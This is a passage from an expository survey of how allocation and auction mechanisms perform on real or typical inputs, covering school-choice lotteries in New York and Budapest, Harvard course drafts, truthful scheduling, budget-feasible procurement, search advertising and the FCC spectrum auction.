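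The last column shows what could have happened if the officials had followed their idea of fairness and had each school run its own lottery. Under deferred acceptance, this gives about 1,100 fewer students their first choice than a single lottery does, and leaves three times as many with no listed program. Even so, the single lottery stochastically dominates for only 16% of students. Separate lotteries give more students their second choice, which can suit someone who would be almost as happy with a second choice as with a first.

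This was a market for leftover places, so the results may not generalize. In a round for the most sought-after schools, far fewer students might be able to get their first choice.

### Budapest and the cost of truthfulness

The assignment with the lowest average rank is a more demanding benchmark than probabilistic serial, since it ignores both school priorities and incentives. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice*, computed it for 10,131 students and 244 secondary schools in Budapest, using lists from 2015. Featherstone, whom they credit with the first economic study of this mechanism, showed that such an assignment is always ordinally efficient, though other ordinally efficient assignments may have a worse average rank.

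Ortega and Klein ran top trading cycles instead of random priority, and cited a theorem by Pycia that in large markets all truthful, Pareto-efficient mechanisms produce the same distribution of ranks. Real school priorities aren't lottery numbers, so top trading cycles only approximates random priority here.

| Budapest | Lowest average rank | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
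| Average rank, submitted lists | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Students without a place, submitted lists | 2,555 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| Average rank, estimated full lists | 2.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Worst rank, estimated full lists | 16 | 244 | 241 |
| Tenth choice or worse, estimated full lists | under 2% | 16% | 41% |

With the submitted lists, requiring truthfulness moves the average placed student down by less than half a place. With the estimated lists, the drop is more than six places, and at least one student gets their last choice. The results differ because the average student listed only 4.1 of the 244 schools, and Ortega and Klein estimated the rest of the rankings with a statistical model. They assumed that students avoid plainly bad strategies and that nobody lost a place they wanted to someone with lower priority. Much of the six-place drop therefore depends on estimated preferences that students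 never submitted.

With the submitted lists, about a quarter of students get no place in every column, partly because Ortega and Klein reduced the number of seats to match the number of students. When looking for the lowest average rank, they count a student with no place as one step below the last school on the student's list, so someone who listed a single school and didn't get in counts as having received a second choice. Leaving such students without a place can improve the benchmark's score, and the averages in the table then omit them.

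A mechanism that minimizes average rank also gives students a reason to misreport their preferences, so they might not submit these lists if the city used it. Ortega and Klein tested this by having up to 80% of the students who missed their first choice move the school they would have received to the bottom of their list. The average rank rose only from 1.48 to 1.54. But the simulated students all followed the same rule, regardless of which schools were popular. Families who had learned from earlier years which schools were competitive would probably use a better strategy. *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein 2022), a later version of the paper, therefore describes the benchmark as an ideal that may be unattainable.

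Course assignment data also give mixed results, though for deferred acceptance rather than random priority. Ortega and colleagues report that Diebold and Bichler (2017) used 19 sets of course data to compare deferred acceptance with a variant that removes its inefficiency, and found no statistically significant difference in ranks in 7 of them.

### From rankings to utilities

With stronger assumptions, a researcher can use rankings to estimate how strongly students prefer one school to another. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017) did this for New York's main high school round in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*. In their model, a student's utility for a school depends on the school's general appeal, how its characteristics suit that student, its distance from home and a random personal element. They fitted the model to the recorded lists and measured utility in units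 of distance. If students are about equally likely to rank a good school three miles away above or below a mediocre one next door, the difference in quality is worth about three miles of travel.

On this scale, where 0% is assigning everyone to a neighborhood school and 100% is the assignment with the highest total utility, the city's new mechanism reached 80%. The mechanism was a version of deferred acceptance, not random priority, so the figure doesn't measure how well random priority would have done.

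The form of the measure is useful all the same. If B is the welfare of a baseline assignment, the share of the possible gain is

(W − B) / (OPT − B)

Unlike the welfare ratio, this share stays the same when the unit and zero point of the utility scale change. With the pure lottery as the baseline, random priority achieves about 95% of the possible gain for 100 people with independent uniform values, and none on the common-ranking instance. The share depends heavily on the baseline. In a city where nearby schools suit most children, B is already high, so the same mechanism would get a lower score.

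The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. Assuming that a mile of travel is equally burdensome for everyone determines how one student's utility compares with another's. A model of this kind can reproduce the intensities of the common-ranking instance only if it allows some students to care far more about quality than others do. If the model leaves out such differences, it will make random priority look good regardless of how well the mechanism actually performs.

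### When people take several items each

Random priority does clearly worse when each person needs several items and takes all of them in one turn. The size of the difference can be seen in course data from Harvard Business School, where about 900 second-year students share roughly 9,000 course seats and each can take ten courses. In each round of the school's draft, a computer picks one course for each student from the list that student submitted. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses each round after that.

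For the 2005–06 academic year, Budish and Cantillon had the lists students submitted and an earlier school survey that they argue reflects students' true preferences. They used the survey to simulate random priority with honest reports and compared the results with those of the draft as students actually played it.

| Ten courses per student | Random priority | Draft, as played |
|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favorite course | 47% | 60% |
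| Average rank of the ten courses (5.5 is perfect) | 8.94 | 8.35 |
| Students who get all ten of their favorites | 29% | 1% |
| Students whose average rank is worse than 12 | over 17% | 1% |

Random priority does worse than the draft, even though students were gaming the draft. If students judge a schedule by its average rank and don't mind risk, then before the order was drawn, 81% of them had a better expected outcome under the draft and 19% under random priority. Random priority does even worse if students dislike risk, because it gives some of them a perfect schedule and others a very poor one.

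Budish and Cantillon call the cause callousness. A student with a good number fills all ten places before the next student chooses any, and doesn't consider whether their tenth choice is somebody else's first. Suppose Ana and Ben take two courses each, with these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If Ana goes first, she takes a and b. Course b adds only 0.2 for her, but it is Ben's favorite, and he is left with c and d. Total welfare is 1.5. If Ben goes first, total welfare is 2.3, so random priority averages 1.9. In the draft, each of them picks one course before either picks a second, and total welfare is 2.3 in both orders.

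The same thing happens in the common-ranking instance, but with one item each, an early chooser can do this damage only once.

A formula shows how the damage grows. Suppose S students need m courses each, there are mS courses with one seat each, and all rankings are random and independent. In the draft's first round, the k-th student finds k − 1 courses gone. Under random priority, the k-th student finds m(k − 1) gone. Averaging over positions, the share of students who get their favorite course is

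1 − (S − 1)/(2mS) in the draft, and 1 − (S − 1)/(2S) under random priority.

For a large class taking ten courses each, that is about 95% compared with 50%. The gap doesn't close as the class grows, so theorems about large markets where each person gets one item are no reason to expect it to shrink here. When each student takes only one course (m = 1), the two mechanisms are the same.

Harvard's real figures are closer together than 95% and 50%, because students agree about the best courses and rank courses strategically in the draft. Two courses were the true first choice of half the students. Since students expected these two to fill up, 68% ranked one of them first, including many who preferred another course. About a quarter of the seats in the two courses went to students whose true favorite was another course.

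Gaming also left room to improve the draft's outcome afterward. Budish and Cantillon's software found trades, involving 84% of students and 15% of seats, that would have benefited everyone who took part. Random priority leaves no such trades, yet it does worse on average. Pareto efficiency was enough for nearly optimal welfare in a large market in Che and Tercieux's single-item model, but it is a poor guide to welfare when each student takes ten courses.

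An organizer can avoid much of the problem without asking people how strongly they prefer each item. The draft does this by letting people take one item per turn, and the published version of the study, Budish and Cantillon (2012), designs a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behavior. Another approach applies when a university runs separate lotteries for courses and rooms. *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation* (2025) considers students who differ only in how much they care about one relative to the other. For these students, a mechanism that pairs the two choices makes some better off and none worse off, judged before the draw, than running random priority separately for each.

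### Simulated markets

Simulations can cover preferences that no school has recorded, and they can include how strongly people prefer one option to another, which real lists omit. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2015), in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, compared the two mechanisms across all possible rankings for small groups with one copy of each item. They found that often neither mechanism can be ranked above the other without knowing how strong the preferences are. Suppose Ana ranks the items a, c, b, Ben ranks them a, b, c, and Cleo ranks them b, a, c. Ana has the same chances under both mechanisms. Probabilistic serial gives Ben a 1/4 chance of his second choice instead of 1/6, and a correspondingly smaller chance of his last choice. Cleo does better under random priority, which gives her b with probability 5/6 instead of 3/4.

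When there are at least as many items as people, the share of cases in which probabilistic serial is better for the whole group approaches zero as the number of people grows. This is consistent with Manea's theorem that random priority is almost never ordinally efficient in a large market. Some other lottery nearly always improves on random priority for everyone, but it usually isn't the one that probabilistic serial produces. In New York, too, switching from random priority to probabilistic serial would have left 6% of students worse off.

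Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, ran a simulation that includes how strongly users prefer one product to another. In each of 100 generated markets, ten shopping agents, each acting for a different user, compete for ten different headphones. Each user weighs six features, such as price, battery life and comfort. Aldridge compared a random assignment, serial dictatorship in a random order, the assignment with the highest total utility, and a new method that sorts users and products along a single dimension.

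On average, 5.0 of the ten users get a product worth less to them than the average product under random assignment, compared with 1.5 under serial dictatorship and 1.3 under the best assignment. Aldridge's main score sums the logarithms of users' gains over the average product, counting any loss as a gain of 0.01. The best assignment scores 20.0, serial dictatorship 18.0 and the new method 17.4. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant.

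That score exaggerates small differences in how many people lose out, because one user who falls just below the average lowers it about as much as cutting another user's gain by a factor of 2,000. Among the users who do gain, the figures imply that the typical (geometric mean) gain is only about 6% smaller under serial dictatorship than under the best assignment. So random priority achieves most of the possible gain, at least in these markets. But some shoppers wanted more of nearly every feature while others deliberately avoided that, and this disagreement helps any mechanism that lets people choose.

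### How close real preferences come to the bad input

The measured losses differ mostly because the studies use different benchmarks. Converting each loss to a welfare ratio requires an assumption about values.

| Data | Assumed values | Ratio for random priority |
|---|---|---|
| New York, one school each | Favorite worth 1, least liked 0, anything in between | at most 1.65 |
| Budapest, estimated full lists | Equal steps from 1 down to 0 over 244 schools | about 1.03 |
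| Harvard, ten courses each | Only the favorite course counts | between 1.8 and 2.1 |

The Budapest figure uses top trading cycles as the stand-in and assumes that value falls in equal steps down a student's ranking. If value fell steeply after the first few schools, the same ranks would imply a much larger loss. For Harvard, the lower limit comes from the draft with honest reports, which shows that at least 83% of students could have had their favorite. The upper limit comes from the fact that this share cannot exceed 100%.

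All of these ratios are far below 67. A ratio that high requires almost complete agreement within the group. Suppose some of 10,000 people submit the common ranking and the others have random, independent rankings. People in the second group have, on average, just over an even chance of finding their favorite still available, whatever everyone else wants, as they would if all rankings were random. If a share q of people submit the common ranking, at least (1 − q)/2 of the whole group therefore get their favorite on average, and the ratio is at most 2/(1 − q). This limit is 4 when half the group submits the common ranking and 20 when 90% do. A ratio above 60 requires more than about 9,660 of the 10,000 people to submit it.

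Preferences in real groups are far from identical. Ortega and Klein call preferences in Budapest highly correlated, but the lowest achievable average rank of students' assigned schools was 2.7. It would have been around 120 if all the students had submitted the same full list and the schools were of equal size. In New York, three fifths of students could get their first choice, and at Harvard, half of students had a favorite outside the two most popular courses.

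The other half of the bad input, sharp differences in intensity, is harder to check. Random priority could lose a lot of welfare in New York if the students who missed their first choice cared much more about it than those who got theirs. Unit-range values would not show this, because they count every favorite as 1. An office could investigate cheaply by asking students, for example, how much further they would have traveled for their first choice. If it asked after the draw, students could not change their own assignments by exaggerating.

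## Scheduling and procurement mechanisms beyond the worst case

The gap between worst-case and typical performance seen in random priority also appears when an organizer assigns tasks to machines or buys services on a fixed budget. For both problems, researchers have also compared mechanisms on every possible input, which doesn't require choosing a distribution.

### Scheduling with payments

Suppose n companies each own a machine, and only the owner knows how long each task would take on it. An organizer assigns the tasks and pays the owners, who each want to maximize their payment minus the time they spend. The organizer wants to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

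The usual truthful mechanism, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), gives each task to the machine with the lowest reported time and pays its owner the second-lowest report. An owner's report determines only whether they get the task at that price, not the price itself, so lying can't help.

VCG minimizes total work, regardless of how that work is spread across machines. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 60 minutes on machine 1 and 61 minutes on any of nine others. VCG gives all ten tasks to machine 1, which takes ten hours, although assigning one task to each machine would take 61 minutes. The ratio of VCG's makespan to the best possible makespan is close to 10. With n machines, this ratio never exceeds n, because the best schedule's total work is at most n times its makespan, and VCG's total work is no higher.

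In 1999 Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved it in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023), even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time.

Randomization roughly halves this figure. Three papers from November 2026 proved that no randomized truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below (n + 1)/2: *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang), and *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li). Li also found a mechanism that achieves exactly this ratio for seven or more machines. The best possible ratio is about 1.506 for two machines and 2 for three, while the exact values for four, five and six are still unknown.

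In the bad input, a central machine has a one-hour task that only it can do in reasonable time, and it shares a one-hour task with each of the other n − 1 machines. If the others do all the shared tasks, all the work is finished in an hour. But a mechanism that considers one shared task at a time has two equally fast machines to choose from and can only toss a coin. The central machine's expected workload is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

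The hard part was showing that considering all the tasks together doesn't improve the guarantee. Li proved that for any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio for every number of tasks, there is another with the same guarantee in which a machine's chance of getting a task depends only on the reported times for that task.

Under Li's mechanism, an owner who could foresee the random draws might still gain by lying. Anastasiadis and colleagues found a mechanism that is truthful even for such an owner, with a ratio of at most (n + 1)/2 + 2√(n ln n) + 2. For 100 machines, this bound is about 95, barely below VCG's 100.

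### VCG when no machine has an overall advantage

VCG does far better on average if each task's times on the different machines are independent draws from the same distribution. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou (2015) proved in *The VCG Mechanism for Bayesian Scheduling* that, with at least as many tasks as machines, VCG's ratio of expectations is at most of order ln n / ln ln n. The ratio is at most 4 if all the times come from one uniform distribution starting at 0, or from one exponential distribution.

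Each task is then equally likely to be fastest on any machine, so VCG in effect assigns tasks to machines at random. The worst case under this assumption is when every task takes the same time on every machine and VCG breaks ties at random. With 10,000 one-hour tasks and 10,000 machines, the busiest machine runs for about 6.7 hours on average, while the best schedule takes one hour. Without the assumption, the worst-case ratio for that many machines is 10,000.

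The average-case result assumes that no machine is expected to be faster than another, which rules out the bad input almost by definition. But one machine is often faster than the rest, for example because it is newer. Suppose machine 1 takes 60 minutes for each of the ten tasks and the others take 72. Even if each of these times changes by up to five minutes, machine 1 is still the fastest for every task, and VCG's ratio is at least 7. The average-case result is therefore reassuring only when the machines are similar.

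### Scheduling without payments

In 2014 Koutsoupias studied a different model, in which the organizer can't pay anyone. The owners want to do as little work as possible, so they would all claim their machines are slow. To prevent this, the model doesn't let a machine finish a task faster than its owner claimed. If a machine needs one hour but its owner claims three, it must spend three hours if it gets the task.

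| | With payments | Without payments |
|---|---|---|
| What an owner wants | High payment, little work | Little work |
| Time spent after overstating | The true time | The reported time |
| What the organizer minimizes | Time until the last machine finishes | Total time spent on tasks |
| Best worst-case ratio, randomized | (n + 1)/2 for n of at least 7 | (n + 1)/2 |

The total time depends on each task separately, so studying one task is enough. The organizer wants to give it to the fastest machine, but a mechanism that always did so would reward owners for overstating their times.

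Koutsoupias proposed two truthful mechanisms, which later work calls K and P. Mechanism P gives each machine a chance inversely proportional to its reported time. Mechanism K gives machine k, with time t_k, the chance

(1/t_k) ∫ ∏ (1 − x/t_i) dx

where the product is over all the other machines and x runs from 0 to the shortest reported time. This is equivalent to a simple lottery. The organizer draws a random number for each machine, uniformly between 0 and its reported time, and gives the task to the machine with the lowest number.

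Under both mechanisms, a machine that doubles its reported time at best halves its chance of getting the task. If it does get the task, it has to spend twice as long on it, so overstating gains nothing. Understating raises the machine's chance of getting the task without shortening the task.

Now suppose one of ten machines needs an hour and the other nine need 1,000 hours each. P gives the task to a slow machine less than 1% of the time, but that raises the expected time to 9.9 hours. Under K, the expected time is 5.5 hours. For n machines, the worst-case ratio is n for P and (n + 1)/2 for K.

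Koutsoupias proved that no truthful mechanism can beat (n + 1)/2. To see why, suppose machines 1 and 2 each need an hour and the other eight need 1,000. A mechanism that treats machines alike and rarely uses the slow ones gives machine 2 the task about half the time, so machine 2's expected work is about half an hour. Claiming to need 1,000 hours must not reduce that expected work, or machine 2 would gain by lying. If machine 2 really needs 1,000 hours, it submits the same report, so its expected work must still be at least about half an hour. There are then nine slow machines, each with at least that much expected work, so the expected time is at least about 1 + 9/2 hours.

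### A constant average that depends on the fastest possible time

*Average-Case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments* (Zhang, 2018) proves that K's average-case ratio is at most 2h + 1.33, however many machines there are, if the machines' times are independent draws from the same distribution. Here h is large enough that a machine's time has at least an 11/12 chance of being at most h times the shortest possible time.

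In the bad input, each slow machine adds half an hour to the expected time because only one fast machine competes with it. If at least half of the n machines are within h times the shortest possible time, each machine adds at most about 2h/n times the fastest machine's time, so all n together add at most about 2h times the fastest machine's time. The chance that fewer than half are this fast is at most about 0.43/n. As in the average-case proofs for random priority, Zhang applies the worst-case ratio of (n + 1)/2 to these rare inputs, which add at most 0.33 to the average.

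Gao and Zhang (2022), in *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case*, found the exact limit for large n. For a single task, the limit is the harmonic mean of the times (1 divided by the average of 1/t) divided by the shortest possible time. P has the same limit because its expected time on any input is the harmonic mean of the machines' times. The table compares this limit with the result of giving the task to a random machine without asking the machines for their times.

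| Distribution of times | Limit for K and P | Limit for a random machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with the "80/20" shape | 1.86 | 7.2 |
| Uniform between 1 minute and 1 hour | 14.4 | 30.5 |
| Uniform between 1 second and 1 hour | 439 | 1,800 |

A Pareto distribution has many short times and a few very long ones. For the 80/20 shape, Zhang's original bound is about 18, roughly ten times the true limit. When the tail is so long that the mean is infinite, the ratio for picking a random machine is also infinite, but K's is still constant. Zhang's theorem therefore shows that K can do better than a mechanism that ignores reports, while the 1/μ theorem does not show this for random priority.

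Zhang describes the result as holding for any distribution, but the constant can be large, as the last row shows, and the proof works only if the shortest possible time is above zero. If times are uniform between 0 and 1 hour, Gao and Zhang's formulas imply that K's average-case ratio is about 190 for 1,000 machines and grows as machines are added. The loss in minutes is much less alarming, since K takes about 6 minutes on average, compared with 4 seconds for the fastest machine and 30 minutes for a random one.

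The theorem assumes that the times different machines need for the same task are independent and identically distributed, which also needs evidence. Zhang cites studies finding that file sizes on web servers follow a Pareto distribution, but this describes how tasks differ from one another, not how machines differ on the same task. If one machine has special hardware and is 100 times faster than 99 others, K's ratio is about 37. Gao and Zhang left open what happens when machines have different distributions or their times are correlated.

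Small random noise doesn't help here, as Zhang points out. If one machine needs an hour and the rest need 1,000, changing each machine's time by a few minutes leaves the ratio almost the same. Random priority's smoothed ratio is constant because noise adds value to items that were worth almost nothing, but under K the noise leaves the slow machines about as slow as before.

### K beats P on every input

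Gao and Zhang also proved that K's expected time is at most P's for any set of machine times. For any two machines, K favors the faster one at least as strongly as P does. So K gives every machine faster than some cutoff at least as much probability as P does, and gives every slower machine less. Moving probability from slower machines to faster ones can't increase the expected time.

For example, if two machines need 1 hour and 4 hours, P chooses the slower one with probability 1/5 and K with probability 1/8. The expected time is 1.6 hours under P and 1.375 hours under K.

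An organizer choosing between K and P can rely on this result without knowing the distribution of times. It holds even when times are correlated or one machine is much faster than the rest, so no average over inputs can reverse it. However, the result doesn't show how large the advantage is. The advantage almost disappears in a large group of similar machines, because both mechanisms approach the same average-case ratio. Gao and Zhang note that P's probabilities are easier to compute, which might matter more in that case.

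Random priority's advantage over the pure lottery also holds on every input.

### Buying from many small sellers

In procurement, the mechanism with the best worst-case guarantee can perform worse on ordinary inputs than one with a weaker guarantee. Suppose an employer on a crowdsourcing site has a fixed budget and wants to buy as much useful work as possible. The employer knows what each worker's service is worth, but only the worker knows what it costs to provide. The mechanism must be truthful and never exceed the budget.

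Rubinstein and Zhao (2022), in *Beyond Worst-Case Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, studied this problem for markets where each seller's cost is a tiny fraction of the budget. They measured the value a mechanism achieves as a share of the most a buyer could get by knowing every seller's cost and paying exactly that. This share is 1 divided by the approximation ratio, so higher is better.

Anari, Goel and Nikzad found a mechanism that guarantees a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more. A clock auction by Ensthaler and Giebe, which in effect sets one price for everyone, guarantees only 50%.

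Suppose 1,000 sellers each have a service that is worth 1 unit to the buyer and costs $1 to provide, and the budget is $1,000. The clock auction sets a price of $1 and buys all 1,000 services. Anari and colleagues' mechanism, which has the better worst-case guarantee, in effect offers each seller a random price. About 37% of the offers are below $1, so those sellers refuse, and the mechanism buys only the other 632 services, for about $1.58 each.

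Random prices are useful when costs differ. Suppose 500 sellers have no costs, the other 500 have a cost of $1, and the budget is $500. A buyer who knew the costs could get all 1,000 services. At a single price below $1, only the 500 sellers without costs accept, and the budget can't cover $1 for everyone. The clock auction therefore achieves 50%, while Anari and colleagues' mechanism still achieves 63%. (Rubinstein and Zhao give a budget equivalent to $1,000 for this example, but a price of $1 would then buy everything.)

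The buyer does better by tossing a coin for each seller to choose between offering $1 and $0 than by making either offer to everyone. The 500 sellers without costs accept either offer and receive $250 in total on average. About half of the others get an offer of $1 and accept it, which costs another $250. The buyer gets about 750 of the 1,000 services, or 75%.

### One mechanism with both merits

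Rubinstein and Zhao's mechanism generalizes this coin toss. It starts with the sellers who have the lowest cost per unit of value and repeatedly extends its purchases to more expensive ones. At each step it chooses the extension that adds the most value per extra dollar spent, counting the higher payments that cheaper sellers then receive. If the budget runs out partway through a step, each seller gets one of two prices at random.

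They proved that, when the costs are known, no uniform mechanism does better on any input. Roughly, a uniform mechanism draws every seller's offer per unit of value from the same distribution. The clock auction and Anari and colleagues' mechanism are both uniform. Some restriction is necessary, because a mechanism that ignores all reports and offers each seller its own fixed price is perfect in the one market that matches those prices.

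In practice the costs are private, and sellers would misreport them if doing so could change their own price. The final mechanism therefore splits the sellers at random into two halves and uses the reports from each half to set prices for the other. In a large market, these prices are almost the same as those from the full market, so the mechanism keeps the 63% guarantee, apart from a loss that shrinks to zero as the sellers become small relative to the budget.

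Rubinstein and Zhao simulated 1,000 sellers with services of equal value and a budget of $20,000, averaging over 100 runs.

| Distribution of sellers' costs | Clock auction | Anari and colleagues | Rubinstein and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around $20 | 82% | 63% | 81% |
| Uniform between 0 and $40 | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Exponential with mean $20 | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| Two peaks, at $10 and $30 | 69% | 63% | 72% |
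| Three peaks, at $5, $20 and $35 | 68% | 63% | 71% |

In every row, the clock auction beats the mechanism with the best guarantee. It also does slightly better than the new mechanism when costs have a single peak or none, because the new mechanism loses a little by estimating prices from half the market. The new mechanism is about three percentage points ahead when costs have several peaks, as might happen in an international market where costs differ between countries.

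These markets are simulated from textbook distributions, and the results also depend on the budget. Under Anari and colleagues' mechanism, a seller with cost c per unit of value sells with probability ln(e − c/r), where r is set so that the mechanism spends the budget. Adding up the payments shows that the mechanism buys exactly 1 − 1/e of the total value whenever the budget equals the sellers' total cost and every seller has some chance of selling. In all five simulations the budget is almost exactly the sellers' total cost, so the table compares the mechanisms at a budget where Anari and colleagues' mechanism does little or no better than its guarantee.

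Rubinstein and Zhao also studied a model in which an adversary chooses the sellers, knowing only how budgets are distributed, and the buyer's budget is then drawn at random. They argue for this model because a platform can easily observe budgets, while workers' costs are hard to learn. The crowdsourcing site Microworkers gave them data on its budgets, which can easily differ by a factor of ten. If at least two budgets are possible, the new mechanism's expected share is always above 1 − 1/e. But however widely budgets vary, for every truthful mechanism there is a market where its expected share is at most 85.4%.

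### Choosing a mechanism

An organizer who ranked mechanisms only by their guarantees would choose K over P and Anari and colleagues' mechanism over the clock auction. K is never worse than P, but with the second choice the organizer would have bought less in all five simulated markets. A worst-case ratio describes performance on one input, and the worst input for one mechanism need not be the worst for another, so the organizer can't tell from guarantees of 63% and 50% which mechanism will do better on an ordinary input.

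When two algorithms do well on different inputs, a programmer can run both and keep the better result. This usually fails for mechanisms, because participants may misreport to influence which result the organizer keeps. Rubinstein and Zhao therefore had to design a new mechanism to combine the strengths of two existing ones.

Mechanisms can also combine good typical performance with a worst-case guarantee by using forecasts. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples for the model with payments. A mechanism by Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan uses a forecast of every machine's time for every task. Its ratio is constant when the forecast is accurate and at most of order n however wrong the forecast is. A mechanism by Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Vlachos needs only a predicted assignment of tasks, but its ratio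 can be of order n² when the prediction is wrong.

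## Bounds computed from the data of one auction or election

After participants submit their bids or votes, an analyst can calculate how bad the outcome could be under any values consistent with them. This gives a worst-case bound for that particular auction or election without assuming which inputs are likely. Researchers have computed such bounds for search advertising and developed fast ways to compute them for elections. For a large spectrum auction, they combined real constraints with estimated values.

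### Search advertising

When someone enters a search query, the search engine auctions the advertising positions on the results page. In a generalized second-price auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The search engine multiplies each bid by a score for that advertiser and gives the best position to the advertiser with the highest product, the next best to the second highest, and so on. Advertisers pay only for clicks, at the lowest bid that would have kept their position.

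This auction isn't truthful. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80, and three advertisers with equal scores value a click at $10, $8 and $4. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser pays $8 per click and gains $200. By bidding $5 instead, they would get the second position at $4 per click and gain $480.

Strategic bidding can put advertisers in the wrong order. Suppose the two positions get 100 and 50 clicks, and two advertisers value a click at $10 and $5. If the first bids $0 and the second bids $5, neither can gain by changing their bid. The first gets 50 free clicks worth $500, and would also net $500 by taking the top position at $5 per click. The total value is $1,000, but the opposite order would give $1,250.

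*Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) proves that the optimal welfare is at most 2.927 times the welfare in any Bayes–Nash equilibrium, so the auction achieves at least 34% of the optimum. In such an equilibrium, each advertiser knows their own value and how likely others are to bid various amounts, and bids as well as possible given that knowledge. The guarantee holds even if values are correlated or advertisers learn how to bid through repeated auctions.

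The proof assumes that an advertiser's score matches the chance that people click on their ad. With other scores, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose two ads are equally likely to attract clicks, but the search engine gives the first a score 1,000 times as high as the second. The first advertiser can then outrank the second even if the first values a click at $1 and the second values it at $900.

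### Inferring a bound from bids

Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, computed bounds from advertisers' bids on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in an auction of a single item, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at $100 and gains $20 on average in equilibrium. A bid of $40 can't win more than a third of the time, because otherwise the bidder would gain more than $20 on average by always bidding $40. The same argument limits how often every other bid wins. These limits imply that the highest competing bid averages at least about $48. So a bidder with a high value either gains a lot or faces high competing bids, which bring the seller revenue, and both the bidder's gain and the seller's revenue count toward welfare.

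To turn this into a bound, the analyst calculates the average highest competing bid that each bidder faces and divides the largest of these averages by the seller's average revenue. If the result is μ, the auction achieves at least this share of the optimum:

(1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

For a single item, μ is at most 1, so the share is at least 63%. If the μ computed from the recorded bids is 0.5, the share is at least 79%.

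For search advertising, Hoy and colleagues replaced the highest competing bid with an average price per click. They reran a week of auctions with every whole-cent bid an advertiser could have made to find the cheapest way to get each number of clicks. They then assigned advertisers to positions to maximize the total cost at these average prices, and divided that total by the search engine's revenue to get μ.

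They did this for eleven search phrases. For nine of them, the lower bound on the auction's share of the optimum was between 78% and 83%. For the other two, it was 51% and 32%. The median bound is 79% and the mean is 73%, although Hoy and colleagues put the average at about 80%.

The bound of 32% is lower than the general guarantee of 34%, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because Bing's scores differed from click probabilities. Without the data, there would be no guarantee. The actual welfare may be much higher than the bound, so a low bound doesn't show that the auction performed badly.

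The bounds depend on advertisers bidding optimally. An advertiser who values a click at $50 but carelessly bids $1 produces the same data as one whose best bid is $1. Assuming optimal bidding rules out the first case, because that advertiser would gain by bidding more. The method also assumes that advertisers' values are independent and that advertisers kept to the same equilibrium all week. The 34% guarantee needs neither independent values nor an equilibrium, so using the data gives a better bound but requires stronger assumptions about behavior.

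Economists more often estimate each bidder's value from their bid and then calculate welfare directly. That requires each bid to correspond to exactly one value, and it needs more data. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many auctions, compared with 100 times as many for Hoy and colleagues' method.

### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations, moved the remaining stations into fewer channels and sold the freed spectrum to mobile carriers. The carriers paid $19.8 billion, and the stations received $10.05 billion.

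The FCC bought the rights in a descending clock auction. Each station first receives a very high offer to go off the air, and the offers then fall round by round. A station that refuses an offer leaves the auction and keeps its license to broadcast, but it may have to change channels, for example from 51 to 41 (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018). Before lowering an offer, a computer checks whether the station still fits into the remaining channels without interfering with those that have left the auction. If the computer can't find a way to fit the station in, the offer stops falling and the FCC buys the station's rights at that price.

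An owner with one station does best by staying in the auction until the offer no longer exceeds the station's value. The auction is therefore truthful for such owners, but it can choose the wrong stations. If all stations receive the same offers, the most valuable leave first, and they keep their places from then on.

Suppose only one channel remains, and a station worth $11 million interferes with ten others worth $10 million each, which don't interfere with one another. The $11 million station leaves the auction first and stays on the air, so none of the others fit. The FCC pays $110 million to take stations worth $100 million off the air, when it could have removed only the $11 million station. This loses about nine times as much value as necessary, and with more $10 million stations the ratio grows without limit.

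The FCC reduced this problem by offering more to stations that interfere with many others. Its offers were proportional to the square root of the product of a station's audience and a measure of its interference. If all the stations in the example have the same audience and the measure counts conflicts, the large station's offer is √10 (about 3.2) times each small station's. The small stations then leave first, and the FCC buys the large one for about $32 million. But if the large station is worth slightly more than $32 million, it still leaves first, and the loss is about three times as large as necessary.

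### Losses under the real interference constraints

The FCC published which pairs of stations would interfere on which channels, so researchers could use the actual constraints. They didn't know what each station was worth to its owner, so they simulated the auction with values drawn from statistical models. The results therefore still depend on an assumed distribution of station values.

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) compares the clock auction with VCG, which always picks the best set of stations, using 20 sampled sets of values for 218 stations around New York, where interference is especially dense. On average, the clock auction lost 4.8% more broadcasting value than VCG and paid stations 24% less. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports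 a smaller test on a similar group of 218 stations. The FCC's scoring increased the loss by about 2% compared with equal offers, but reduced payments by 31%.
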